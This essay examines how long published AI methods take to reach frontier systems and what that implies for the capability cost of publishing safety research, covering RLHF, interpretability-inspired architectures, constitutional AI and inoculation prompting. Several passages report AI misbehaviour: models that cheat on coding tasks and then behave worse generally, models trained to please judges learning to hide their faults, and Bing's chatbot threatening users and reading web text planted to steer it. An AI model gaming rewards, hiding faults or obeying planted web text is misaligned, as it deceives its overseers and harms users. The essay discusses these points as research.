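A developer that reads about a 2× speed-up has good reason to expect a smaller gain. On a $100 million training run, a 2× gain would save $50 million, but a 1.1× gain would save only $9 million. If the new method also had a one-in-ten chance of wasting half the budget, the expected loss would be $5 million, leaving $4 million of the smaller saving to pay for engineering and trial runs. The developer might reasonably wait for someone else to test the method at scale.

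Wen and colleagues argue that weak baselines and small tests have held back the adoption of new optimizers. They infer this from published papers, not from what companies have said. Their argument has some support from inside a company, since Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Testing a method properly takes time. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse near the end of training, when the learning rate falls, so developers have to run comparisons to the end. They also have to test several model sizes to see whether the gain grows or shrinks as models get larger. These tests could account for part of the lag, even for a method that every developer read about on the day of publication.

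### How fast methods improve each year

Most later work starts from the estimate of yearly progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fitted a formula in which error falls with model size, data and time, using results from more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8× a year. The estimate covers pretraining only.

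More recent estimates from existing models tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks and got about 6× a year. Their figure ranged from 1× to 50× depending on which family of Llama models they used to estimate the effect of extra computation. Epoch AI's best guess in 2026, which includes post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

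Controlled experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, paired open model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions gave about 15× in total, or 1.57× a year. The combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains (44×), as it was for Gundlach and colleagues' components.

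| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extended from small experiments | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining, 2019–2025, small experiments | 1.6× |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Some of the disagreement is statistical. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies may decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If companies with better methods use less data, their models will perform well despite the smaller datasets. A formula like the one in the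 2024 study will then underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much improvement to the passage of time.

Whitfill roughly calculates that the 2024 study could have overstated the growth rate ninefold. Correcting the overall estimate by that much would reduce the gain from 2.8× a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill stresses that the discrepancy could have many other causes, and that the study would be biased toward understating growth if the companies with the most data also had the best methods.

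Researchers also dispute whether the measured gains come from new methods at all. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, imagines a world that switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the usual calculation would show steady algorithmic progress every year, even though nobody had invented anything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because companies were building larger models. If so, researchers might have found different methods if computing budgets had stayed fixed.

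In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that methods were improving efficiency by about 4× a year. He wrote that frontier companies often find gains of around 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Byrnes suspects that the 4× estimate counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency that a company lost by spreading its training over more chips.

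Other figures that look similar measure different things. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the efficiency of running finished models improves about 3× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 10× a year for growth in effective compute, which is the product of cheaper hardware (1.5×), higher spending (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×), rounded down.

How much a lag matters depends on how quickly methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ. Suppose a developer adopts every new method eight months late. If methods improve by 3× a year, then to reach the same performance it needs 3^(8/12), or about 2.1 times, as much computation as a developer with no lag. If they improve by only 1.24× a year, Patel and Han's figure for model recipes, it needs about 1.15 times as much. The 1.24× figure comes from small models and leaves out gains that appear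 only at scale. The 3× figure may include gains from building larger models, which a developer could get without adopting anything new.

### AI agents that re-run papers

If careful testing delays adoption, AI agents that can test published methods might shorten the lag. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents can repeat published experiments in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science and removed one results figure at a time, which gave 310 tasks. For each task, an agent had 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 data-centre chip to reproduce the missing figure by running the experiment itself. If the original experiment was too large, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version.

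The team also trained its own agent, Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that delegates much of the programming to GPT-5.5. Faraday was trained on the machine learning tasks and outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of them. On papers about AI in science, which it was not trained on, it outscored both on 60% of tasks, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

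An AI judge produced these scores, and its rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.19). The experts didn't agree much with one another either (0.30), and the team had deliberately chosen contentious cases for this comparison.

All the agents did worse on newer papers, and within machine learning they did worst on papers about language models. Falck and colleagues suspect that newer papers are harder partly because their experiments are larger and therefore harder to scale down. These are also the papers that frontier developers are most likely to care about. The team tried eight larger tasks, allowing up to eight hours on eight newer chips, and Faraday beat Claude on five of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so agents can probably do better now.

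The compute limit is a bigger obstacle to using such tests for adoption decisions. Even at full speed, a seventh of an H200 can do about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations in an hour. Training the largest model in the optimizer re-test on its largest dataset took about 1.4 × 10²¹, more than 2,500 times as many. An agent within Falck and colleagues' limits could therefore check whether a method works on a tiny model, but not whether it still helps at a billion parameters.

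Agents may be more useful for testing changes to training data. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data were the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. But Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, so tests on small models could be misleading here too.

AI companies say AI has sped up their research. Tadepalli notes that each company reports different statistics, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed-up comes from testing ideas, let alone ideas from published papers.

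### Faster small tests and full-scale adoption

Shortening small tests would shorten some lags more than others. Suppose a company starts a large pretraining run every January and July, and needs three months to test a new method. A method published in February is ready in May and enters the July run. If agents cut the testing to a day, it still enters the July run. But a method published in May, which would have been ready in August and waited until January, would now enter the July run, six months earlier. If papers appear evenly through the year, the average saving is three months, the same as the reduction in testing time.

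This assumes that small tests are enough. If the company also needs two months to train a medium-sized model with the new method, agents can't remove that delay by working faster, because most of it is computing time. The saving should be larger for prompts and agent software, which need no such training.

Agents could also help developers reject weak methods sooner. The re-test of optimizers needed long searches for good settings. An agent could run such searches for every new paper, which would expose many exaggerated claims before developers ran expensive tests. But agents might also find many more methods that work on small models. If the computing power for medium-sized tests didn't grow to match, each method could wait longer to be tested.

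## Safety methods that reached commercial systems

The optimizers and model designs in those tests were meant to save computation, so a developer that adopts one uses it as intended. Other researchers publish methods to make AI safer, and companies sometimes adopt these because they also improve products.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case is RLHF, which DPO later simplified. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of RLHF in June 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip from each pair. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

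For a chatbot, the model that predicts people's preferences (the reward model) gives each answer a score r:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores 1.1 points higher should win about 75% of comparisons. The chatbot then trains by reinforcement learning to maximise

r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

As in DPO, p₀ is the answer's probability before this training, and β controls how close the chatbot stays to its original behaviour. A model that drifts too far from that behaviour tends to produce bad answers that the reward model scores too highly.

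Moving RLHF from robots to language took longer than its inventors had planned. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls a mid-2017 prototype that used an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano hoped to have a language version by mid-2018, but OpenAI finished its first one in 2019, after building much of the software for working with large language models.

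| Event | Date | Months since the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI applies RLHF to language models | September 2019 | 27 |
| OpenAI uses it to train models to summarise | September 2020 | 39 |
| OpenAI announces InstructGPT | January 2022 | 55 |
| Anthropic describes a research assistant trained with RLHF | April 2022 | 58 |
| DeepMind describes Sparrow, a research chatbot | September 2022 | 63 |
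| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 65 |
| Anthropic releases Claude | March 2023 | 69 |
| Meta releases Llama 2 | July 2023 | 73 |
| Google releases Gemini | December 2023 | 78 |

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in January 2022, which suggests a lag of 55 months from the 2017 paper to commercial use.

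That date may be too early. OpenAI's later index of its models lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the largest models in this series until late 2022, as trained with supervised learning on highly rated answers. The first model it lists as trained with reinforcement learning is text-davinci-003, which came out in the same week as ChatGPT. By that record, the lag was 65 months.

OpenAI had co-invented the method, so it spent hardly any of those months learning about it. The company first needed language models good enough to benefit from human feedback.

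The dates for rivals are also less independent than they look. DeepMind co-wrote the 2017 paper and later hired Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language and became a senior author of the Sparrow paper. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and included Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper. Meta is the only developer in the table without an obvious tie to the original team. Its Llama 2 came out eight months after ChatGPT and was well behind GPT-4.

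### The dispute over ChatGPT

Christiano published the post in January 2023 to answer critics who thought RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied in the comments. They disagreed about most steps of the argument.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed first about whether ChatGPT had needed RLHF. Habryka considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and therefore the main reason for ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and noted that text-davinci-003 seemed only modestly better than text-davinci-002. He thought ChatGPT did well because it was a conversational assistant that was easy to try, and the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. Habryka replied that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce,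 and that supervised training gave a company less control over what the chatbot said. This control mattered because earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners by saying offensive things.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano considered this close to certain, and pointed to John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka would have counted RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano as evidence that others would have done the work, but knew of none at companies focused on capabilities.

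The table partly supports Habryka, since every team in it that used RLHF before ChatGPT had ties to the 2017 authors. But the time an independent team would have needed to rediscover RLHF is unknown. None appears in the table before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and after that every company could see that the approach worked, so the later dates don't measure independent rediscovery.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, out of a total of $200–500 billion in 2023. Christiano at first thought $10 billion was far too high, but was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% in a total defined that broadly. Christiano estimated that such an increase might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful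 AI by 1 to 4 weeks.

Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka argued that the extra money would go to companies trying to build general AI, and that each dollar would speed things up three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google, which would bring more companies into the field and make regulation harder.

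Both ranges are estimates of the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not of publishing the RLHF papers. OpenAI could have published the papers without releasing a chatbot, or released a chatbot that used supervised training instead. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, while Christiano attributed much less. In a footnote added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that their own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

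Christiano also doubted that a delay would have helped much. If companies had avoided RLHF, Christiano expected that people would have underestimated AI for longer and then increased investment more suddenly once they noticed, cancelling most of the benefit of the delay. Christiano also thought that most useful safety work happens when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so a few extra weeks in 2018 would have been worth little. Christiano conceded to critics that the follow-up research RLHF was supposed to make possible mostly did not work on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could perhaps have waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

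### Bing's chatbot as a test

A few weeks later, in February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that seemed to provide an accidental test of the first disagreement. Users soon published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if Gwern was right, the chatbot had been built with the next best technique and was not commercially viable, and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

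Another commenter thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but doubted it, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave failures much worse than ChatGPT's.

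The test could not settle the question. Microsoft did not publish how it trained the chatbot, so the test's central premise remained a guess. In March the company revealed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. The chatbot could also search the web, and some users deliberately put text online for it to find. Microsoft's quick fix was to limit the length of conversations, which required no retraining.

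Two training methods can produce equally good answers to ordinary questions but differ greatly in how often they produce terrible ones. The earlier comparison of text-davinci models missed this difference, but Bing drew attention to it. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the terrible answers.

Later experiments fit this distinction. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons, which supports Christiano's claim about typical quality. But the team warned that the model was less robust than commercial products and that hostile prompts could produce weak answers. Meta's Llama 2 team reported that many of its members had initially preferred supervised training, but that reinforcement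 learning proved highly effective, particularly given its cost. Supervised training could probably have produced a popular chatbot in 2022, but perhaps not one that a large company would have been comfortable releasing.

### From induction heads to new architectures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changed products directly. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, could speed up AI progress indirectly by giving other researchers ideas for better designs.

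The most cited example begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. The researchers measured it by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They considered it relevant to safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to anticipate. They traced much of it to "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared, an induction head will predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

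Nine months after Anthropic put this work online, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models. These models process a text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, so the computation they need grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. But state space models were worse at language than attention-based models, and the team wanted to know why.

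The paper tests small models on two artificial tasks, which it describes as "proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers". In the induction task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the input. In the associative recall task, it has to remember several pairs of items and, when shown one item, give its partner. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

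| Layer | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (existing state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (existing) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 (new) | 100 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100 | 100 |

Fu and colleagues designed the H3 layer to pass these tests. One part of the layer keeps the last few tokens, another stores information for the rest of the text, and multiplying the signals together lets the layer compare tokens. With 125 million parameters, H3 reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 21.0 on web text, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6.

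The next paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), also draws explicitly on interpretability. It takes its test tasks from "recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and generalises H3 into a design called Hyena. Hyena matched the performance of a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20% less computation. The paper's acknowledgements thank the researchers who had studied the inner workings of transformers.

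These links are as firm as any in the case histories above, because the adopters state them. The evidence is weaker on exactly what they adopted. Associative recall was an older test, for which Fu and colleagues cite earlier work, but interpretability gave them a reason to think that passing it would matter for language. Even so, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, counts better state space models among the practical successes of interpretability.

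### Whether a frontier system uses the result

In 2023 the safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that, to Chan's knowledge, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. No leading developer is known to have used the H3 or Hyena architectures unchanged, but parts of H3 survived in later designs, one of which is now used in a model close to the frontier.

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) designed a state space model that selects which tokens to retain. They say this idea built on intuition from tasks such as induction heads. They based their layer's structure partly on H3, and Dao was also a lead author of the H3 paper.

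A smaller component of H3, which keeps the last few tokens, was also reused. It is equivalent to a short convolution, which computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring positions. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) added such convolutions to DeltaNet and described them as a generalisation of H3's component. DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which uses a running memory instead of comparing every token with every other. The paper also tried a hybrid with two ordinary attention layers, following H3.

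*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) combined ideas from DeltaNet and Mamba-2 into Gated DeltaNet, which still has short convolutions, as *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Gated DeltaNet into Kimi Delta Attention, which gives the model finer control over what it forgets. The paper's test model, with 48 billion parameters, outperformed one with full attention and produced text up to six times as fast when the context was a million tokens long.

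In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention, and the diagram in Moonshot's announcement shows convolutions in the Kimi Delta Attention layers. Moonshot ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models it tested (Kimi, 2026). If that is close enough to the frontier, the lag was 52 months from the induction heads paper and 43 months from H3.

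This chain is a reconstruction from separate papers, none of which traces it from end to end. It is weak evidence of a large capability cost.

The surviving component, which Gu and Dao call "a standard local convolution", is simple, and its measured benefit is small. In the DeltaNet experiments with 340 million parameters, adding it lowered perplexity from 29.1 to 28.2 and raised average accuracy on common-sense questions from 41.3% to 42.1%. It helped more on one test of finding facts in a document, raising accuracy from 4.5% to 12.8%. Adding it to another design made perplexity slightly worse.

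The main ideas in Kimi Delta Attention also have other origins. Linear attention dates from 2020, and the rule for updating the memory goes back to 1960 work on adaptive circuits. Researchers already knew that attention took a lot of computation on long texts and had been looking for replacements for years. Without Anthropic's paper, they would probably still have noticed that the replacements were bad at recall, though perhaps later.

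Other recent models use related designs. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as adopters of linear attention, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) already describes its use in "frontier models". Raschka reports that Qwen3-Next took Gated DeltaNet from the published paper. The model was released in September 2025, nine months after the paper. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses four short convolutions in every layer, but Willison quotes the company as saying that Inkling is not the strongest model available. Attributing every use of linear attention or short convolutions to work on induction heads would exaggerate the influence of interpretability. MiniMax-01, for example, uses a form of linear attention with a different history.

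Some of these methods also spread through the people who worked on them. Songlin Yang, lead author of the DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet papers, also co-wrote *Kimi Linear*. Yu Zhang, who is thanked in the acknowledgements of the Gated DeltaNet paper, became the first author of *Kimi Linear*. Moonshot's quick progress from Gated DeltaNet to its own version is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company without these contacts could have adapted the method.

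### Views on publishing interpretability research

The H3 paper helped start a debate among safety researchers in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability work. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that researchers should decide case by case, weighing how much each result helps safety against how much it helps capabilities. They said a result could speed up AI development by directly improving a model, by inspiring a better design (as with H3), or by leading to tools that let engineers find problems faster.

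They recommended publishing results widely if they had little potential to improve capabilities, and sharing riskier ones with a few trusted groups first. They warned that a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one, because a few findings have most of the effect. They also thought interpretability might have had so little effect on capabilities only because it was not yet very good.

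Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction heads paper, favoured publishing much more freely. Nanda wanted a large academic field, which secrecy would prevent, and thought the indirect effects of basic research were too hard to predict to be worth much worry. Nanda also thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, because a researcher whose result would do harm if published should usually have worked on something else. Nanda still thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help capabilities researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models.

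Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But Soares thought that if researchers ever understood models well enough to prevent a disaster, they would probably find such insights along the way, and would have to make their work private before they did. Soares proposed a network of researchers at different organisations who would share results and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares thought it much more important, however, to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

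All of them believed that interpretability had done little for capabilities so far, so Kimi K3 doesn't clearly prove any of them wrong. But it is a reason to wait longer before declaring a publication harmless. In 2023, H3 looked like a small academic result that no leading company wanted, and a study that ended then would have recorded it as unadopted. However, H3's influence on K3 was minor and passed through at least three other designs, the sort of indirect effect that Nanda thought nobody could usefully predict.

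### Constitutional AI and inoculation prompting

Two more recent methods have shorter lags. In December 2022, Anthropic researchers published constitutional AI, which replaces some of the human feedback in RLHF with feedback from a model. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, then trains on the revisions. A model then uses the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices train the reward model.

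Inoculation prompting, which researchers first described in October 2025, deals with bad habits that a model picks up in training. For example, a model rewarded for cheating on coding tasks may become less trustworthy in other ways too. With inoculation prompting, developers state in the training instructions that cheating is allowed in these tasks, so the model is less likely to learn to break rules in general. They leave this permission out when people use the model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a change of this kind reduced broader misbehaviour by 75 to 90% in its experiments, even though the model still cheated on the training tasks.

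The table uses the same grades as the earlier case histories, and an asterisk marks self-adoption.

| Method | First described | Documented use | Months | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI* | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 | Stated |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3 | Similar in form |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Qwen2, June 2024 | 18 | Stated |
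| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 24 | Stated |
| Inoculation prompting* | October 2025 | Claude, by November 2025 | 1 | Stated |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 using rewards from a model that followed written rules to judge whether the chatbot had refused harmful requests properly. This resembles constitutional AI, but the two methods appeared so close together that OpenAI may well have developed its own independently. The firm evidence that other developers adopted constitutional AI comes from Alibaba and DeepSeek, 18 and 24 months after it was published, though a developer that keeps its training methods private could have adopted it much earlier. Inoculation prompting would be even harder to track, because it changes only the instructions used in training.

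### Whether uptake by other developers is a cost

Safety researchers often publish so that other companies will adopt their methods. A method that prevents disasters is worth much less if only one developer uses it. A long lag between publication and adoption therefore delays the benefit of a safety method as well as any speed-up in capabilities.

The same method can serve different purposes at different companies. Alibaba reported using constitutional AI to make Qwen2 follow guidelines on safety and values. DeepSeek used it to train V3 on questions without a checkable answer, with the model voting on its own responses. DeepSeek reported that this substantially improved V3's scores in subjective evaluations. A study that recorded only adoption dates would treat the two cases alike, although the first mostly improves safety and the second at least partly improves capability.

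RLHF made chatbots less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions, which also made them easier to sell. Some of Christiano's critics thought the safety benefit was partly an illusion, because a model trained to please human judges may learn to hide its faults. Christiano answered that researchers could still study those faults in models trained without RLHF, and that if RLHF had not existed, companies would have covered up the faults with cruder fixes.

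Moonshot gained capability from the induction heads paper by using a short convolution. It could do this without understanding how its model worked, so the adoption did nothing for safety. Any safety benefit of the paper has to come from other researchers who used it to study models.

Inoculation prompting shows how difficult the two effects can be to separate, even within one company. It makes a model less likely to generalise from cheating to worse behaviour. It also lets the developer keep training tasks it would otherwise have to repair or discard, which could save time and money on the next model.

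## What the lags imply for the cost of publishing safety research

A researcher who has found something like inoculation prompting may want to know its capability cost, meaning how much publishing it would speed up AI capabilities. This cost depends on both the adoption lag and the rediscovery time, because publication speeds up frontier developers only while they would otherwise have lacked the method. The simple model below combines the two for illustration. It is not a published result, and most of its inputs are assumptions.

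### The acceleration window

Suppose a frontier system first uses a published method L months after publication. Without the publication, a frontier developer would have rediscovered the method after D months and first used it M months after that. The acceleration window is the period in which frontier systems have the method only because somebody published it:

window = D + M − L

If the result is negative, the window is zero, because developers would have been using their own version before the published one reached a frontier system.

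Suppose rediscovery takes six months, Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 or its scaling laws, and adoption takes eight months, as it did for multi-token prediction. If developers need as long to use their own discovery as a published one, M is also 8 and the window is 6 + 8 − 8 = 6 months. If they can use their own discovery after two months, the window is 6 + 2 − 8 = 0, and publication doesn't speed up the frontier.

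M could be shorter than L, because inventors have a head start in using their own methods. It could be longer, because a published method may come with outside replications that save a developer some testing. Much of the delay, such as waiting for the next large training run, is the same either way and cancels out. When M and L are equal, the window is the rediscovery time, however long the lag is.

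A short lag therefore doesn't prove that the cost of publishing was high. Z.ai reported using a form of multi-teacher distillation a month after Xiaomi's report, but Z.ai may well have already been running its own version, in which case Xiaomi's report didn't speed up its adoption. Short lags and short rediscovery times probably tend to go together, because companies can adopt a method fastest when they are already working on something similar.

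A long lag doesn't prove a low cost either, although it can rule out a cost in the years before the method is adopted. Kimi K3 came out 52 months after the induction heads paper that influenced part of its design. The paper sped up K3 only if developers would have needed more than 52 months to arrive at that part without it. But a researcher in 2022 who was worried only about the next three years could have ignored this route, since any effect on K3 came later.

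Rediscovery time is the hardest input to estimate, even in hindsight. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano writes that people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. Both happened well over a year before Google's paper on the technique. By that account, the rediscovery time was negative for at least one frontier developer.

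Writers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, drew the opposite lesson in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). They thought progress had slowed drastically because the idea stayed for a few years within a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that used OpenAI's models. Christiano replied that the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect. Both explanations fit the dates. The window depends on when a developer would have used the technique, not when it first heard of it.

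### How large the lead is

The size of the speed-up depends on how much the method helps. If effective compute grows r-fold a year, it grows by a factor of r^(t/12) in t months. A method that multiplies effective compute by g therefore puts the frontier ahead by the number of months in which ordinary growth would have achieved the same gain:

lead in months = 12 × ln(g) / ln(r)

Multiplying this by p, the chance that a frontier developer adopts the method, gives the expected lead.

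For a method with a gain of 1.1× when effective compute grows threefold a year, the lead is 12 × 0.095 / 1.099, or about one month. If the chance of adoption is one in ten, the expected lead is about three days. No study has measured p for AI safety methods. (In the medical study that Ioannidis describes, five of 101 promising technologies reached licensed use.)

The table shows the lead in months, if developers adopt the method, for other values of g and r.

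| Gain | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.5× | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2× | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 10× | 25.2 | 12.0 | 7.1 |

Threefold growth is close to some estimates for better methods alone. It leaves out the growth in computing power, which makes the lead from a single method look too long, because a method is worth less time when everything else is improving faster. *From AGI to ASI* uses tenfold growth for methods and computing power combined. Multiplying Epoch AI's best guess for methods (10× a year) by the growth in training computation (about 5× a year) gives about 50× a year.

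The window also limits the lead. A 10× method would put the frontier 25 months ahead at r = 3, but if the window lasts six months, publication can't bring any milestone forward by more than six months, because developers would have had the method by the end of the window anyway.

### What happens after the window closes

Once the window closes, frontier systems would have the method even if no one had published it. In the example with a six-month window and a one-month lead, most milestones due during the window arrive a month early. In the simple model, milestones due a year or more later arrive when they would have without the publication.

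If dangerous systems are still years away, publishing safety research now does almost no harm unless early gains compound. The Conjecture writers argued that they do, because progress looks exponential for much of its course, so a small push now can bring a catastrophe much closer. They gave the example of a discovery that attracts another $2 billion of investment in capabilities. If that money grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12 billion after ten years.

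Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that exponential growth doesn't have this effect. If capabilities grow in proportion to their current level, doubling them today brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. Shah also noted that the "small" push in Conjecture's graph brought the catastrophe forward by between a third and a half of the remaining time. He asked, about the investment, why the discovery should be worth the same amount no matter when it is made.

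Shah's reply is correct if progress is exponential. A lead outlasts the window only if progress speeds up as AI improves, for example because better AI systems do more of the research. Suppose being a month ahead makes research 5% faster. Over a six-month window, developers gain an extra 0.3 months, or about nine days, which they keep after the window closes. With a one-in-ten chance of adoption, the expected lasting speed-up is a little under one day. The 5% is invented, but this effect matters more now than it did during the 2023 debate, because AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

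Christiano thought that slower progress later would offset some of the lead, because faster progress today uses up easy improvements that people would otherwise have made later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better language model agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that time close to the arrival of dangerous systems is twice as valuable as time now, in which case losing one day now and regaining half a day later would break even.

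This argument is weaker for a typical method that saves computation. Christiano notes that the offset must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. The half-day estimate was for agents, which had attracted little investment at the time, and Christiano expected a smaller effect for more efficient language models. A commenter who had worked with the research group AI Impacts on past advances in AI and other technologies also urged caution, because large advances in their data did not seem to change the rate of progress afterwards. That work was unpublished and the dataset was small.

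### Estimates for the whole field

Christiano also suggested a way to compare the harm and benefit of safety research as a whole, in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It has three factors:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which Christiano put at 1% to 10%.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore this side effect, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. Christiano guessed 10%.
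- C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. Christiano used 10.

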